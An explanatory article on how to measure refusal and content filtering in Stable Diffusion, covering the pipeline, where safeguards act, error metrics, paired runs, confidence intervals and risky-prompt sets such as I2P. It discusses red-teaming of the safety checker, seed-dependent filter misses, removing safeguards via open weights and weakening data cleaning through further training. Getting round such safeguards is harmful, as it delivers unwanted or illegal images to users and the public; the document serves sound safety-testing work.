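# Using Stable Diffusion to test refusal and content filtering in text-to-image generation

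## How Stable Diffusion makes an image and where a safeguard can act

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released the first version publicly in August 2022. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, and run the model on their own computer. OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen, comparable systems of the time, ran only on their makers' servers.

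Models of this kind will also produce images that their operators do not want to deliver, such as pornography or gore. A safeguard is any measure to stop unwanted images, whether it acts on the training data, the prompt, the generation process or the finished picture. Stable Diffusion suits the study of safeguards because a researcher can fix the model, its settings and its safeguards (together called a test bed), then change one of them and compare the pictures. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, two of the model's developers list research on the safe deployment of potentially harmful models among the model's intended uses. They also warn that the training data contain adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

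### From prompt to picture

*Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model files, runs the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" through Stable Diffusion 1.4 one component at a time.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, then pads or cuts the list to a fixed length. Text past the limit never reaches the image model, so a tester who writes long prompts has to check what was cut. A text encoder then converts each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token in its context.

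Stable Diffusion starts a picture as random noise in a compressed form, called a latent, rather than in pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the data in a digital image describe details people can't perceive, and that earlier diffusion models spent a lot of computation on them. They therefore trained an autoencoder, which uses one network to compress a picture and another to rebuild it, and ran the diffusion process on the compressed version. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each takes 786,432 numbers. Its latent in Stable Diffusion is 64 by 64 with four values at each position, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

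The network that works on latents is a U-Net, and it has one job, which is to predict noise. In training, the developers took the latent of a captioned picture, mixed in a known amount of noise, and adjusted the network to reduce its error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the step (which sets the noise level), $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of that noise. The U-Net takes in the caption through cross-attention. In several layers, each position in the latent draws on the embeddings of the words most relevant to it.

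To make the astronaut, the software runs this in reverse. It fills a latent with pure noise, and the U-Net estimates the noise in it. A component called the scheduler uses this estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The tutorial repeats these two steps 25 times. The decoder half of the autoencoder then turns the result into a 512 by 512 picture in a single pass. An ordinary image filter has no picture to inspect until this last step.

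Left alone, the U-Net follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for models that draw from class labels. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

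The tutorial sets the guidance scale $g$ to 7.5. If the empty prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, the software uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A single network can make both predictions because the developers dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples in later version 1 checkpoints. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as $w$, where $g = 1 + w$, a common source of confusion when people compare settings across papers.)

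Ho and Salimans found that guidance improves the quality of samples but reduces their variety. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which samples match the guiding information better but differ less from one another. Strong guidance makes the model follow a harmful prompt as closely as a harmless one, and a rate of unsafe images measured at a guidance scale of 7.5 may not hold at 3, so the scale is part of the test result.

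Newer models mostly keep the same steps but change some of the components. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, which uses Qwen-Image as its example, describes the same sequence of text encoder, repeated denoising and decoder. It also describes some models as using a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, and sometimes more than one text encoder.

### The seed

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that initializes it. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the software should produce the same image of the astronaut. A new seed gives a different horse, pose and background.

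Changing the seed can also change whether a filter blocks the image. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used 15 seeds to generate images from a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked eight of the images, none of them explicit. When they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Someone who tried the Trump prompt only once could have concluded either that the filter blocks it or that it doesn't.

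The same seed does not always produce the same image. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* recommends generating the noise on the CPU, because GPUs use a different random number generator. The generator's state also changes each time a script uses it, so a second call produces a different image unless the script resets the seed. Even with these precautions, results can differ because some numerical operations vary with the hardware and software.

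### CLIP and cosine similarity

The text encoder in version 1 comes from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors so that a matching image and text lie close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For each batch of 32,768 pairs, they adjusted the model to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion wrong pairings.

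"Close together" means cosine similarity: multiply two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths.

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for the same direction. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three. The astronaut picture is (2, 2, 1), the text "a person on a horse" is (2, 1, 2), and the text "a bowl of soup" is (1, −2, 2). Each vector has length 3. The picture and the first text give (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89, and the picture and the second text give (2 − 4 + 2) / 9 = 0.

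To filter out pictures of riders, someone could store the CLIP embedding of "a person on a horse" and flag any picture whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. The astronaut picture would be flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. The safety checker, the image filter distributed with Stable Diffusion, works this way, comparing a picture's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings of sensitive concepts.

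The system uses CLIP in two separate components. The text encoder produces an embedding for each token of the prompt, and these embeddings guide the U-Net. The safety checker uses CLIP to reduce the finished image to a single vector. A tester can change either component without changing the other.

### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest place a safeguard can act is the training data. Developers can remove unwanted pictures before training. The user still receives an image and sees no message, but the image may lack the unwanted content because the model never learned to draw it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained one model design (not Stable Diffusion) on collections with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images, then generated 10,000 pictures from each version, nine tenths of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content.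 An automatic judge rated 16.6% of the pictures unsafe even for the version trained on the clean collection, compared with 26.4% for the most contaminated. On the harmless prompts, every version stayed at about 1%, so a tester who used only those would have seen no benefit from cleaning the data. Replacing the text encoder with a safety-trained one lowered the 16.6% to 9.6%, and the researchers attribute much of the remainder to the image network's ability to combine things it has learned separately.

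A safeguard on the prompt acts before the model removes any noise. The simple kind is a content filter, a separate component that inspects a prompt or an image and blocks it. When it blocks a prompt, the user gets a message instead of a picture. *InGuard* (2026), a safety framework from the Alibaba AAIG group, sorts prompts more finely, into unsafe, risky and benign. It blocks the unsafe ones and alters the embeddings of the risky ones so that the model draws a safe picture that departs somewhat from the request.

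Developers can also act during generation. They can change the model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen subject (concept erasure), or use the guidance formula to push each step away from unwanted content. The user again sees a harmless picture, though it may look odd. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) object in *GuardPaint* that most existing safeguards act before or after generation and often produce only a refusal. Their system repairs the picture as it forms and accepts an edit only if it improves compliance with the policy and still fits the prompt. *InGuard* also has a detector at this stage. It estimates the clean latent partway through and halts the run if the estimate looks unsafe, so the user gets no image. This skips at least half of the denoising steps on the requests it stops.

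The last point where a safeguard can act is after the model has generated the finished image. A copy of the code on Hugging Face shows that when the safety checker flags an image, the software replaces it with a black one and logs a warning that suggests another prompt or seed.

### Refusal, blocking and harmless output

A refusal is a system's visible failure to deliver a requested image, whether it returns a message, an error or a blank picture. Blocking is narrower and refers only to the action of a content filter. A block normally produces a refusal, but an overloaded server can also return an error, and a script that doesn't check the cause will count that error as a block.

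An unblocked, harmless image is the outcome most likely to mislead, because a safeguard inside the model may have worked or the model may have failed to draw what the prompt described. According to the model card, version 1 can't render legible text and struggles with prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere". If a prompt requests a placard with an abusive slogan, the placard may carry gibberish even with every safeguard switched off.

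In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 100 harmful requests to the model, keeps every picture, and records which ones the image filter flags. A judge, who may be a person or a program, then labels each picture according to whether it counts as harmful in the test.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the image | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 40 |
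| Filter passes the image | 20 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A false positive is a harmless image that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful image that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of harmful images that the filter flags, 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

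$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The safe response rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a refusal or a harmless image. With the filter on, 100 harmful requests led to 40 refusals and 40 harmless images, a rate of 80%, which is much higher than the filter's recall of 60%. But half of the requests produced nothing harmful even without a filter, so the filter added only 30 percentage points. Calculating that contribution requires the safe response rate without the filter as well as with it.

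Precision also depends on the mix of images. If the same filter checks 1,000 pictures from ordinary users, ten of them harmful, it catches six of the ten at the same error rates. It also flags 198 of the 990 harmless pictures, since the table shows a fifth of harmless images being flagged, and precision drops from 75% to about 3%. F1 doesn't distinguish between the original result, with 75% precision and 60% recall, and a filter with 60% precision and 75% recall. An operator worried about missed images should prefer the filter with higher recall, while one worried about annoyed customers should prefer the one with higher precision.

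All these counts depend on the policy. Rando and colleagues found that the safety checker targets sexual content and does not cover violence. A gory picture that gets through is a false negative if the policy forbids gore, but a correct pass if it forbids only nudity. An over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the stated policy allows, so not every false positive is one. The ten false positives in the table are not over-refusals, because all 100 requests were harmful. The blocked swimsuit pictures are over-refusals under any policy that permits swimsuits.

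### What open weights allow

Filling in that table requires access that commercial interfaces rarely give. Their users see the 60 pictures that passed and 40 refusals, but can't tell which refusals blocked a harmful picture, so they can't calculate precision or recall.

Open weights give a tester access to the missing pictures. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the published set of model files, the safety checker has its own folder beside the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder, so a tester can run the model and the filter separately. Hugging Face also documents a version of the pipeline that returns a flag for each picture and includes the flagged pictures. A tester can change one of the filter's numerical thresholds, rerun the filter on the same saved pictures, and count the resulting errors of each kind. Repeating a seed lets the tester compare the same astronaut with a safeguard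 on and off, which avoids confusing the safeguard's effect with chance differences between unrelated pictures.

Researchers can also inspect the model's internal states, which the detector in *InGuard* depends on. This access lets them test explanations that they could not test with only prompts and images. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that part of their model's remaining unsafe output came from an identifiable direction in the text embeddings. When they removed that direction, the unsafe share rose from 15.6% to 16.8%, which counts against the idea.

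Access to the weights also lets people remove a safeguard, so tests on Stable Diffusion can show how a safeguard works while it is in place, but not whether it will stay in place. Customers can sometimes turn off safeguards on hosted services too. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, turns on a safety checker for web use of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, but lets customers disable it when they call the model from their own software. The effect of cleaning the training data can't be switched off in this way, but further training can weaken it. Friedrich and colleagues took the model trained on the cleanest data and trained it further on a small set of real images, all of them safe, and its share of unsafe pictures rose by 8.7 percentage points.

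## Preparing the test bed: model version, settings and paired runs

Stable Diffusion versions differ in their text encoders, training data and supplied filters, and a safeguard that works on one version may do worse on another. The table compares five versions as they stood in late 2026.

| Version | Text encoder | Filtering of training data | Licence | Availability | Image filter in the model files |
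|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | For looks and size; adult material remains | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | CompVis' page on Hugging Face | Safety checker |
| 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | As for 1.4 | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Original page gone since 2024; users' copies | Safety checker, though a copy may lack it |
| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | For sexual content | OpenRAIL++ | Original page gone since 2025; users' copies | None |
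| XL | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and CLIP ViT-L | Not documented | OpenRAIL++-M | Stability AI's page on Hugging Face | None |
| 3.5 Large | Two CLIP models and T5-xxl | "Filtered" public data plus synthetic data; no details | Stability AI Community License | Stability AI's page on Hugging Face | None |

The CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens of a prompt. T5-xxl, a text-only language model that version 3.5 uses alongside CLIP, accepts up to 256, according to the model description on Replicate. Version 3.5 may therefore process all of a long prompt that version 1.4 cuts off halfway, so running the same prompt file on both versions can test them on different text.

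The training data differ more. Version 1 was trained on LAION-2B(en), the English part of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned web images. According to a copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, the developers filtered the images by size, estimated attractiveness and likelihood of a watermark, none of which targets nudity or gore.

For version 2.0, Stability AI removed sexual images, and some users protested. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, then the company's head, replied that no critic could explain why a model should include both sexual images and pictures of children. The developers then trained version 2.1-base for another 220,000 steps with an apparently looser setting, "punsafe=0.98", listed in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The number is a cutoff on a classifier's estimate that a picture is unsafe, and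 0.98 is lenient. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the index, chose 0.45 when it wanted to remove most sexual images from the same collection.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates less nudity than version 1.4. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, counted 47.5% to 66.4% fewer exposed body parts in its images across four sets of sexual prompts. Some of that drop may come from the new text encoder rather than the filtered training data, since the two versions differ in both.

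Only version 1 comes with the safety checker. The Hugging Face file lists for XL and 3.5 Large have no folder for it, and neither does the list for version 2.1 from before its page disappeared. Someone who downloads one of these later models and runs it unchanged has no image filter.

Licences matter mainly for version 3.5, whose licence is free for research and for companies with annual revenue below $1 million. But Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), a notice from a model-sharing site, says that Stability AI's use policy has prohibited generating sexually explicit content with its models since July 2025. That policy is worth reading before testing nudity safeguards on version 3.5.

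### Why so much work still uses version 1.4

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022, is still the usual choice. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) uses it as the main model, "following common settings in prior works", and Zhang and colleagues give much the same reason.

Convention is a good reason to use version 1.4, because a new safeguard's score means little without older safeguards' scores on the same model, and most of those come from version 1.4. The model also produces harmful pictures often enough to test a safeguard. With no safeguard, it produced nudity for 80% to 96% of the prompts in the three adversarial sets that Park and colleagues used. If a model did so for only 5% of prompts, a tester who sent 100 prompts would have about five harmful pictures for a safeguard to prevent, too few to tell a good safeguard from a mediocre one.

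The drawback is that rankings can change on another version. *AEGIS* (2026) compares concept-erasure methods on versions 1.4 and 2.1. Two older methods removed nudity slightly better on 2.1, while the paper's own method did worse. For Van Gogh's style and churches, every method was less robust on 2.1. *AEGIS* attributes the older methods' gain to the filtered training data, and the losses to a new encoder and dataset that leave concepts more entangled. This is plausible, but the encoder and the data changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

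Checks on other versions also tend to be narrow. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) lists as a limitation that its tests beyond version 1.4 cover only nudity, and Park and colleagues call their results on four newer models preliminary. Version 1.4 is the right choice for studying the safety checker or for comparing a method with published ones, but it is only a starting point for a claim about image generators in general.

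### The LAION-5B finding

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He also found new candidates by using classifiers and searching for similar pictures, and outside parties then verified them.

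LAION withdrew the index at once. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version that leaves out 2,236 links matching lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had identified. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But matching finds only pictures that somebody has already listed, so the total including unlisted material could be higher.

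The index contains links, not images (LAION, 2023), but anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures. A tester has no reason to download it, because running version 1.4 requires only the weights, and a project that does need training images can use Re-LAION-5B. However, according to the version 1.4 model card, the model memorized some images that appeared more than once in its training data, and cleaning the index in 2024 did not change the 2022 model.

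The Stanford report recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion for download. Runway, which hosted version 1.5, took the model's page down in 2024. Users have since uploaded copies. For one of these, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that the copy mirrors the deprecated original and has no connection with Runway.

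Version 1.4 was trained on the same data, and the objection still applies even though the model remains available. The recommendation is about distribution, so running an existing copy on a closed research machine is easier to defend than publishing a new one, as a team does when it releases an altered version 1.4 with its paper. Testing is also risky because the model learned from both adult material and pictures of children, so an unfiltered run on sexual prompts could accidentally produce an illegal image.

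Version 2.1 is also hard to get because Stability AI's page for it disappeared from Hugging Face in November 2025, according to a forum thread there, *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*. Users couldn't tell whether the company had deleted the model or made it private. Older software that fetches a settings file from that page now stops with an error.

### The paired run

In a paired run, the tester generates images with the safeguard off and then on, keeping the prompt, seed, sampler (also called the scheduler), step count and guidance scale the same. Park and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps and the same sampler for every method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with seed 42 unless a prompt set came with its own seeds.

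An output filter such as the safety checker doesn't change the picture, so the tester needs to generate each picture only once. The tester runs the filter on the saved picture, and a judge who doesn't know the filter's decision labels the same file. Every picture then falls into one of the four combinations of label and decision.

A safeguard inside the model changes the image itself, so the tester has to generate one image with the safeguard and one without, then compare them. The shared seed keeps them similar at first, but a strong safeguard can make the second image quite different, with another pose or background. The pair then controls for less of the chance variation.

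Some samplers, including the one Park and colleagues used (DDPM), add fresh noise at every step. If the safeguard's code draws a random number from the same generator, every later step receives different noise, and the images made with and without the safeguard differ for a reason unrelated to safety. Giving the safeguard a separate generator prevents this. To check for other variation, a few prompts can be run twice with the safeguard off. The two sets should match, and any difference between them shows how much the hardware and software vary on their own.

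### Example: an output filter on 800 images

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to version 1.4 with four seeds each, saves the 800 pictures, and runs an output filter on them.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Harmless | 24 | 456 | 480 |
| Total | 264 | 536 | 800 |

The filter missed 80 of the 320 harmful pictures, a miss rate of 25%, and blocked 24 of the 480 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. It raised the safe response rate from 60% to 90%, and the remaining 10% were harmful pictures that reached the user.

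That 10% is an estimate, and another 200 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses how different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for shares:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of independent observations, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.10$ and $n = 800$, the Wilson interval is 8.1% to 12.3%. The more common formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same answer here but fails when harmful pictures are rare. If a tester sees none in 30 tries, the common formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 11.4%.

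But the 800 pictures aren't 800 independent observations. Four pictures from one prompt share its wording, and if the filter misses one of them it will probably miss others. Suppose the 80 missed pictures fall like this:

| Missed pictures, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 161 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Twelve prompts each produced three or four harmful pictures that the filter missed. If every picture had an independent 10% chance of being harmful and getting through, fewer than one prompt in 200 would produce that many.

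To correct for this, the tester calculates the share of missed pictures for each prompt (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and then the variance of those 200 shares. If the pictures were independent, the variance would be about 0.1 × 0.9 / 4 = 0.0225. The variance in the table is 0.0546, which is 2.43 times as large. So the 800 pictures carry about as much information as 800 / 2.43 ≈ 329 independent ones, and the Wilson interval with $n = 329$ runs from 7.2% to 13.7%.

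Statisticians call the factor of 2.43 the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, here about 0.48. If the four pictures always agreed, $\rho$ would be 1, the design effect 4, and the effective sample just 200. The interval would then run from 6.6% to 14.9%, twice as wide as the naive one.

The miss rate of 25% needs a different correction, because its denominator counts only harmful pictures and some prompts produce more of them than others. The simplest method is a bootstrap, in which the computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all four pictures of each, and recalculates the miss rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives the 95% confidence interval.

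Published samples can be much smaller than 800. Park and colleagues tested variants of their safeguard in three trials of 30 prompts. On average, the full version failed on 6.7% of prompts, and a version that applied one fixed correction to every prompt failed on 45.6%. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. A third variant, which acted midway through denoising instead of at the start, failed on 12.2%. But the standard deviations between trials were 5.8 points for the full version and 8.4 for this variant, so these results alone don't establish whether acting earlier is better.

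### Example: a safeguard inside the model

For a safeguard that changes the picture, the four cells count pairs. Suppose the same 200 prompts and four seeds give these results with a concept-erased version of the model:

| | Safeguard on: harmful | Safeguard on: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off: harmful | 58 | 262 | 320 |
| Safeguard off: harmless | 12 | 468 | 480 |
| Total | 70 | 730 | 800 |

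Harmful pictures fell from 320 to 70, a net drop of 250. Across the pairs, the safeguard removed harm in 262 cases, and harm appeared in 12 cases that had been harmless. A few such reversals are normal, since any change to the model changes the picture. If they all come from one kind of prompt, the safeguard may be causing them. The tester can get an interval for the net drop by resampling whole prompts, as before.

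The 468 pairs with two harmless pictures are also worth checking, because a safeguard can spoil a picture that needed no change. Zhang and colleagues measure this by comparing the picture generated with the safeguard to the original model's picture for each harmless prompt.

### What to record

A label such as "Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps, seed 42" isn't enough to repeat a test. The version 1.4 model card uses a sampler called PNDM by default, where Park and colleagues used DDPM, and the copy on Hugging Face has one loading example in float16 and another in bfloat16, which round numbers differently. Any of these choices can alter the picture. A usable record includes:

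- the source of the model, the exact revision, and a hash (digital fingerprint) of each weight file
- the sampler and its configuration, step count, guidance scale, picture size and numerical precision
- the seed of every picture, and whether the CPU or the GPU generated the noise
- the hardware and the versions of the software libraries
- every prompt in full, including any negative prompt (text describing what the model should avoid)
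- the safeguard's version and thresholds
- each saved picture with the filter's raw score, its decision and the judge's label
- every failed or excluded run, with the reason

*DSS* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, lists a similar package for release: source code, prompt lists, set-up instructions, plotting scripts and logs of the original output. The logs are especially useful because someone repeating the work can use them to find the first picture that differs, rather than seeing only that the totals differ.

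### Common faults

A filter can be off without anyone noticing. Microsoft Azure's catalogue lists a variant of Stable Diffusion 2 that fills in missing parts of pictures. In its sample output, the field for detected unsafe content is "null" because the model doesn't check for any. A script that treats "null" as "no" will record every picture as having passed inspection. Testers can catch this by running a picture that the filter is known to flag through the whole system at the start and end of each session.

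The model can also change while its name stays the same. Hugging Face's history of the safety checker's folder in version 1.4 shows one upload in August 2022 and two in February 2023 that added the weights in another file format. Those changes may be harmless, but it is harder to be sure about copies uploaded by strangers. Some copies are also conversions, such as Hugging Face's copy of version 2.1-base for Apple chips. If an official page disappears and the tester has to use a copy, comparing its hashes with those of the original files, or of a colleague's copy of them, will show whether the files are the same. A converted file will have a different hash even if the model is otherwise unchanged, so the tester should regenerate some old pictures from their seeds and compare them.

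A tester who wants to know about particular prompts needs several seeds for each, because the filter can block a prompt on some seeds and pass it on others, as it did with the swimsuit prompt. One seed per prompt is efficient for estimating an average over many prompts, because 800 different prompts with one picture each would give a narrower interval than the 200 prompts above. The seeds should then differ between prompts. If every picture used seed 42, they would all start from the same noise, and any quirk of that noise would affect the whole test.

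The last fault is to choose the filter's threshold using the same prompts that are used to calculate the final score. If a tester tries 20 thresholds on the 200 prompts and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. It is better to set the threshold on 100 prompts and report the error rates on the other 100. The split has to be by prompt, because a random split of the 800 pictures would put pictures from the same prompt in both sets.

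## Choosing what to request: prompt sets, harmless stand-ins and legal limits

The examples so far used only harmful requests. They show what a filter misses, but give little idea of how often it gets in the way of people who have done nothing wrong. A fuller test uses three groups of prompts:

- disallowed requests, which the policy clearly forbids
- risky-looking requests, which the policy allows although they resemble forbidden ones
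- ordinary requests, such as a bowl of soup or a bridge at dusk, which serve as a control

If a policy bans nudity, harmless requests that look risky might include requests for pictures of swimwear, a breastfeeding leaflet or an anatomical diagram. The most informative ones differ from a disallowed request in a single detail, like the matched prompts in OVERT, a prompt set built to measure over-refusal.

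Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts from each group to three filters and counts the refusals.

| | Disallowed | Risky-looking | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 98 | 70 | 1 |
| Filter B | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Filter C | 95 | 8 | 9 |

Without the risky-looking prompts, Filter A looks best, though it may be little more than a list of words for body parts. Without the ordinary prompts, Filter C beats Filter B in both remaining columns. Without the disallowed prompts, a filter that was switched off would score best.

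Filter C's 9% matters because most requests are ordinary. If a service receives 100 disallowed requests, 400 risky-looking ones and 9,500 ordinary ones, Filter C wrongly refuses 887, Filter A 375 and Filter B 135. Filter A misses two disallowed requests, Filter C five and Filter B ten. So C is worse than A on both counts, while the choice between A and B depends on how the operator weighs missed requests against wrong refusals.

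Testers usually have to write their own harmless prompts that look risky. *InGuard* notes that most published sets contain only risky prompts. Six-CD also includes ordinary web captions and copies of its risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted, but neither of these additions is aimed at borderline cases.

A prompt's group describes only the request, so the tester should record the picture's label separately. For example, an allowed request for a swimmer can produce a nude, and a filter that blocks that picture is working correctly.

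### I2P

Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) is a standard set of risky prompts for Stable Diffusion. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, LAION and other partner organisations collected it in September and October 2022 from Lexica, a searchable site of pictures that Stable Diffusion users had made. They searched for 26 keywords, such as "bullying", "vandalism" and "nudity", took the prompts of up to 250 pictures for each, and removed duplicates. That left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Each entry gives the prompt, the original picture's seed and guidance scale, and the share of ten new pictures made from the prompt that automatic classifiers flagged.

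Lexica's search used CLIP to compare keywords with the pictures, not with the wording of the prompts. Many I2P prompts therefore look innocent, and a text-scoring tool rated only 1.5% of them toxic. This makes the set useful for testing image filters and safeguards inside the model, since real users also get unwanted pictures from innocent wording. It is a poor test of a prompt filter, because a filter that passes most of I2P may be classifying the prompts correctly. Many of them don't belong in the disallowed group.

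Studies of nudity commonly use only the 931 prompts in the sexual category. With no safeguard, classifiers flagged about 35% of version 1.4's pictures in that category and 39% across all seven, so most were harmless. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar rate, 32%, for the whole set.

The share of pictures flagged as unsafe varies a lot between models. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten pictures per I2P prompt. When the models had no added safeguard, classifiers flagged 24.7% of the pictures from FLUX.1 Dev, another open model, and 45.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. So a safeguard that did nothing would have a safe response rate of about 75% on FLUX.

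The flagged pictures also cluster in certain prompts. If every FLUX picture had an independent 24.7% chance of being flagged, 94% of the prompts would produce at least one flagged picture in ten tries:

$$1 - (1 - 0.247)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

The actual figure was 54%. The other 46% of prompts produced nothing for a safeguard to prevent.

A tester can run the set once with the safeguard off and keep only the prompts that produced a harmful picture, provided the final test uses new seeds for both halves of each pair (safeguard off and safeguard on). If the tester reuses the original pictures as the "off" half, every picture in that half will be harmful because of how the prompts were chosen. For example, if the prompts produce a harmful picture half the time, a useless safeguard that only changed the picture at random would seem to remove half the harm.

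I2P has other weaknesses. Its prompts reflect what Stable Diffusion's users typed in 2022 and what the model generated for them at the time. A few prompts name real people, which can create legal problems when testing for nudity. Because the set has been public for years, developers may also have tuned their safeguards on it.

### Newer prompt sets

Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt partly so that each prompt would produce harmful pictures more often. They drew up 14 categories from the usage policies of seven companies and platforms, then gathered 12,251 prompts. Some came from older sets, including I2P, and the language model GPT-4o wrote others. GPT-4o reworded all of them to be clearer. The researchers removed near-duplicates, used GPT-4o to assign the categories, and had people check its assignments. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped those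 whose pictures lacked the intended content. For each of the 6,432 that remained, a person recorded which visible elements made the pictures risky.

The table compares the result with I2P and T2ISafety, a much larger set from 2025. The shares of risky pictures come from the same comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| | I2P | T2ISafety | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,703 | About 70,000 | 6,432 |
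| Categories | 7 | 12 | 14, in 6 groups |
| Source of category labels | Search keywords | Automatic text moderation | GPT-4o with human checks |
| Written reason for each label | No | No | Yes |
| Share of pictures judged risky | 32% | 51% | 74% |

With the written reasons, a judge can look for a specific element in the picture instead of deciding whether it is "inappropriate" in general.

The wider range of categories also matters, because testing only explicit pornography would make Stable Diffusion XL look safer than version 1.4. XL produced risky pictures for 71% of those prompts and version 1.4 for 98%, but on bloody content XL's rate was higher, at 82% compared with 68%.

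These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures was risky. If each picture had an independent 50% chance of being risky, that share would be 75%. So version 1.4's average of 79% on T2I-RiskyPrompt can't be compared with its 39% on I2P, which is a share of pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models carry greater risk. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average, at 92%, but it was one of the two models used to decide which prompts stayed in the set, which probably raised its score. The selection can't be the whole explanation, because HiDream, which wasn't used in it, reached 90%.

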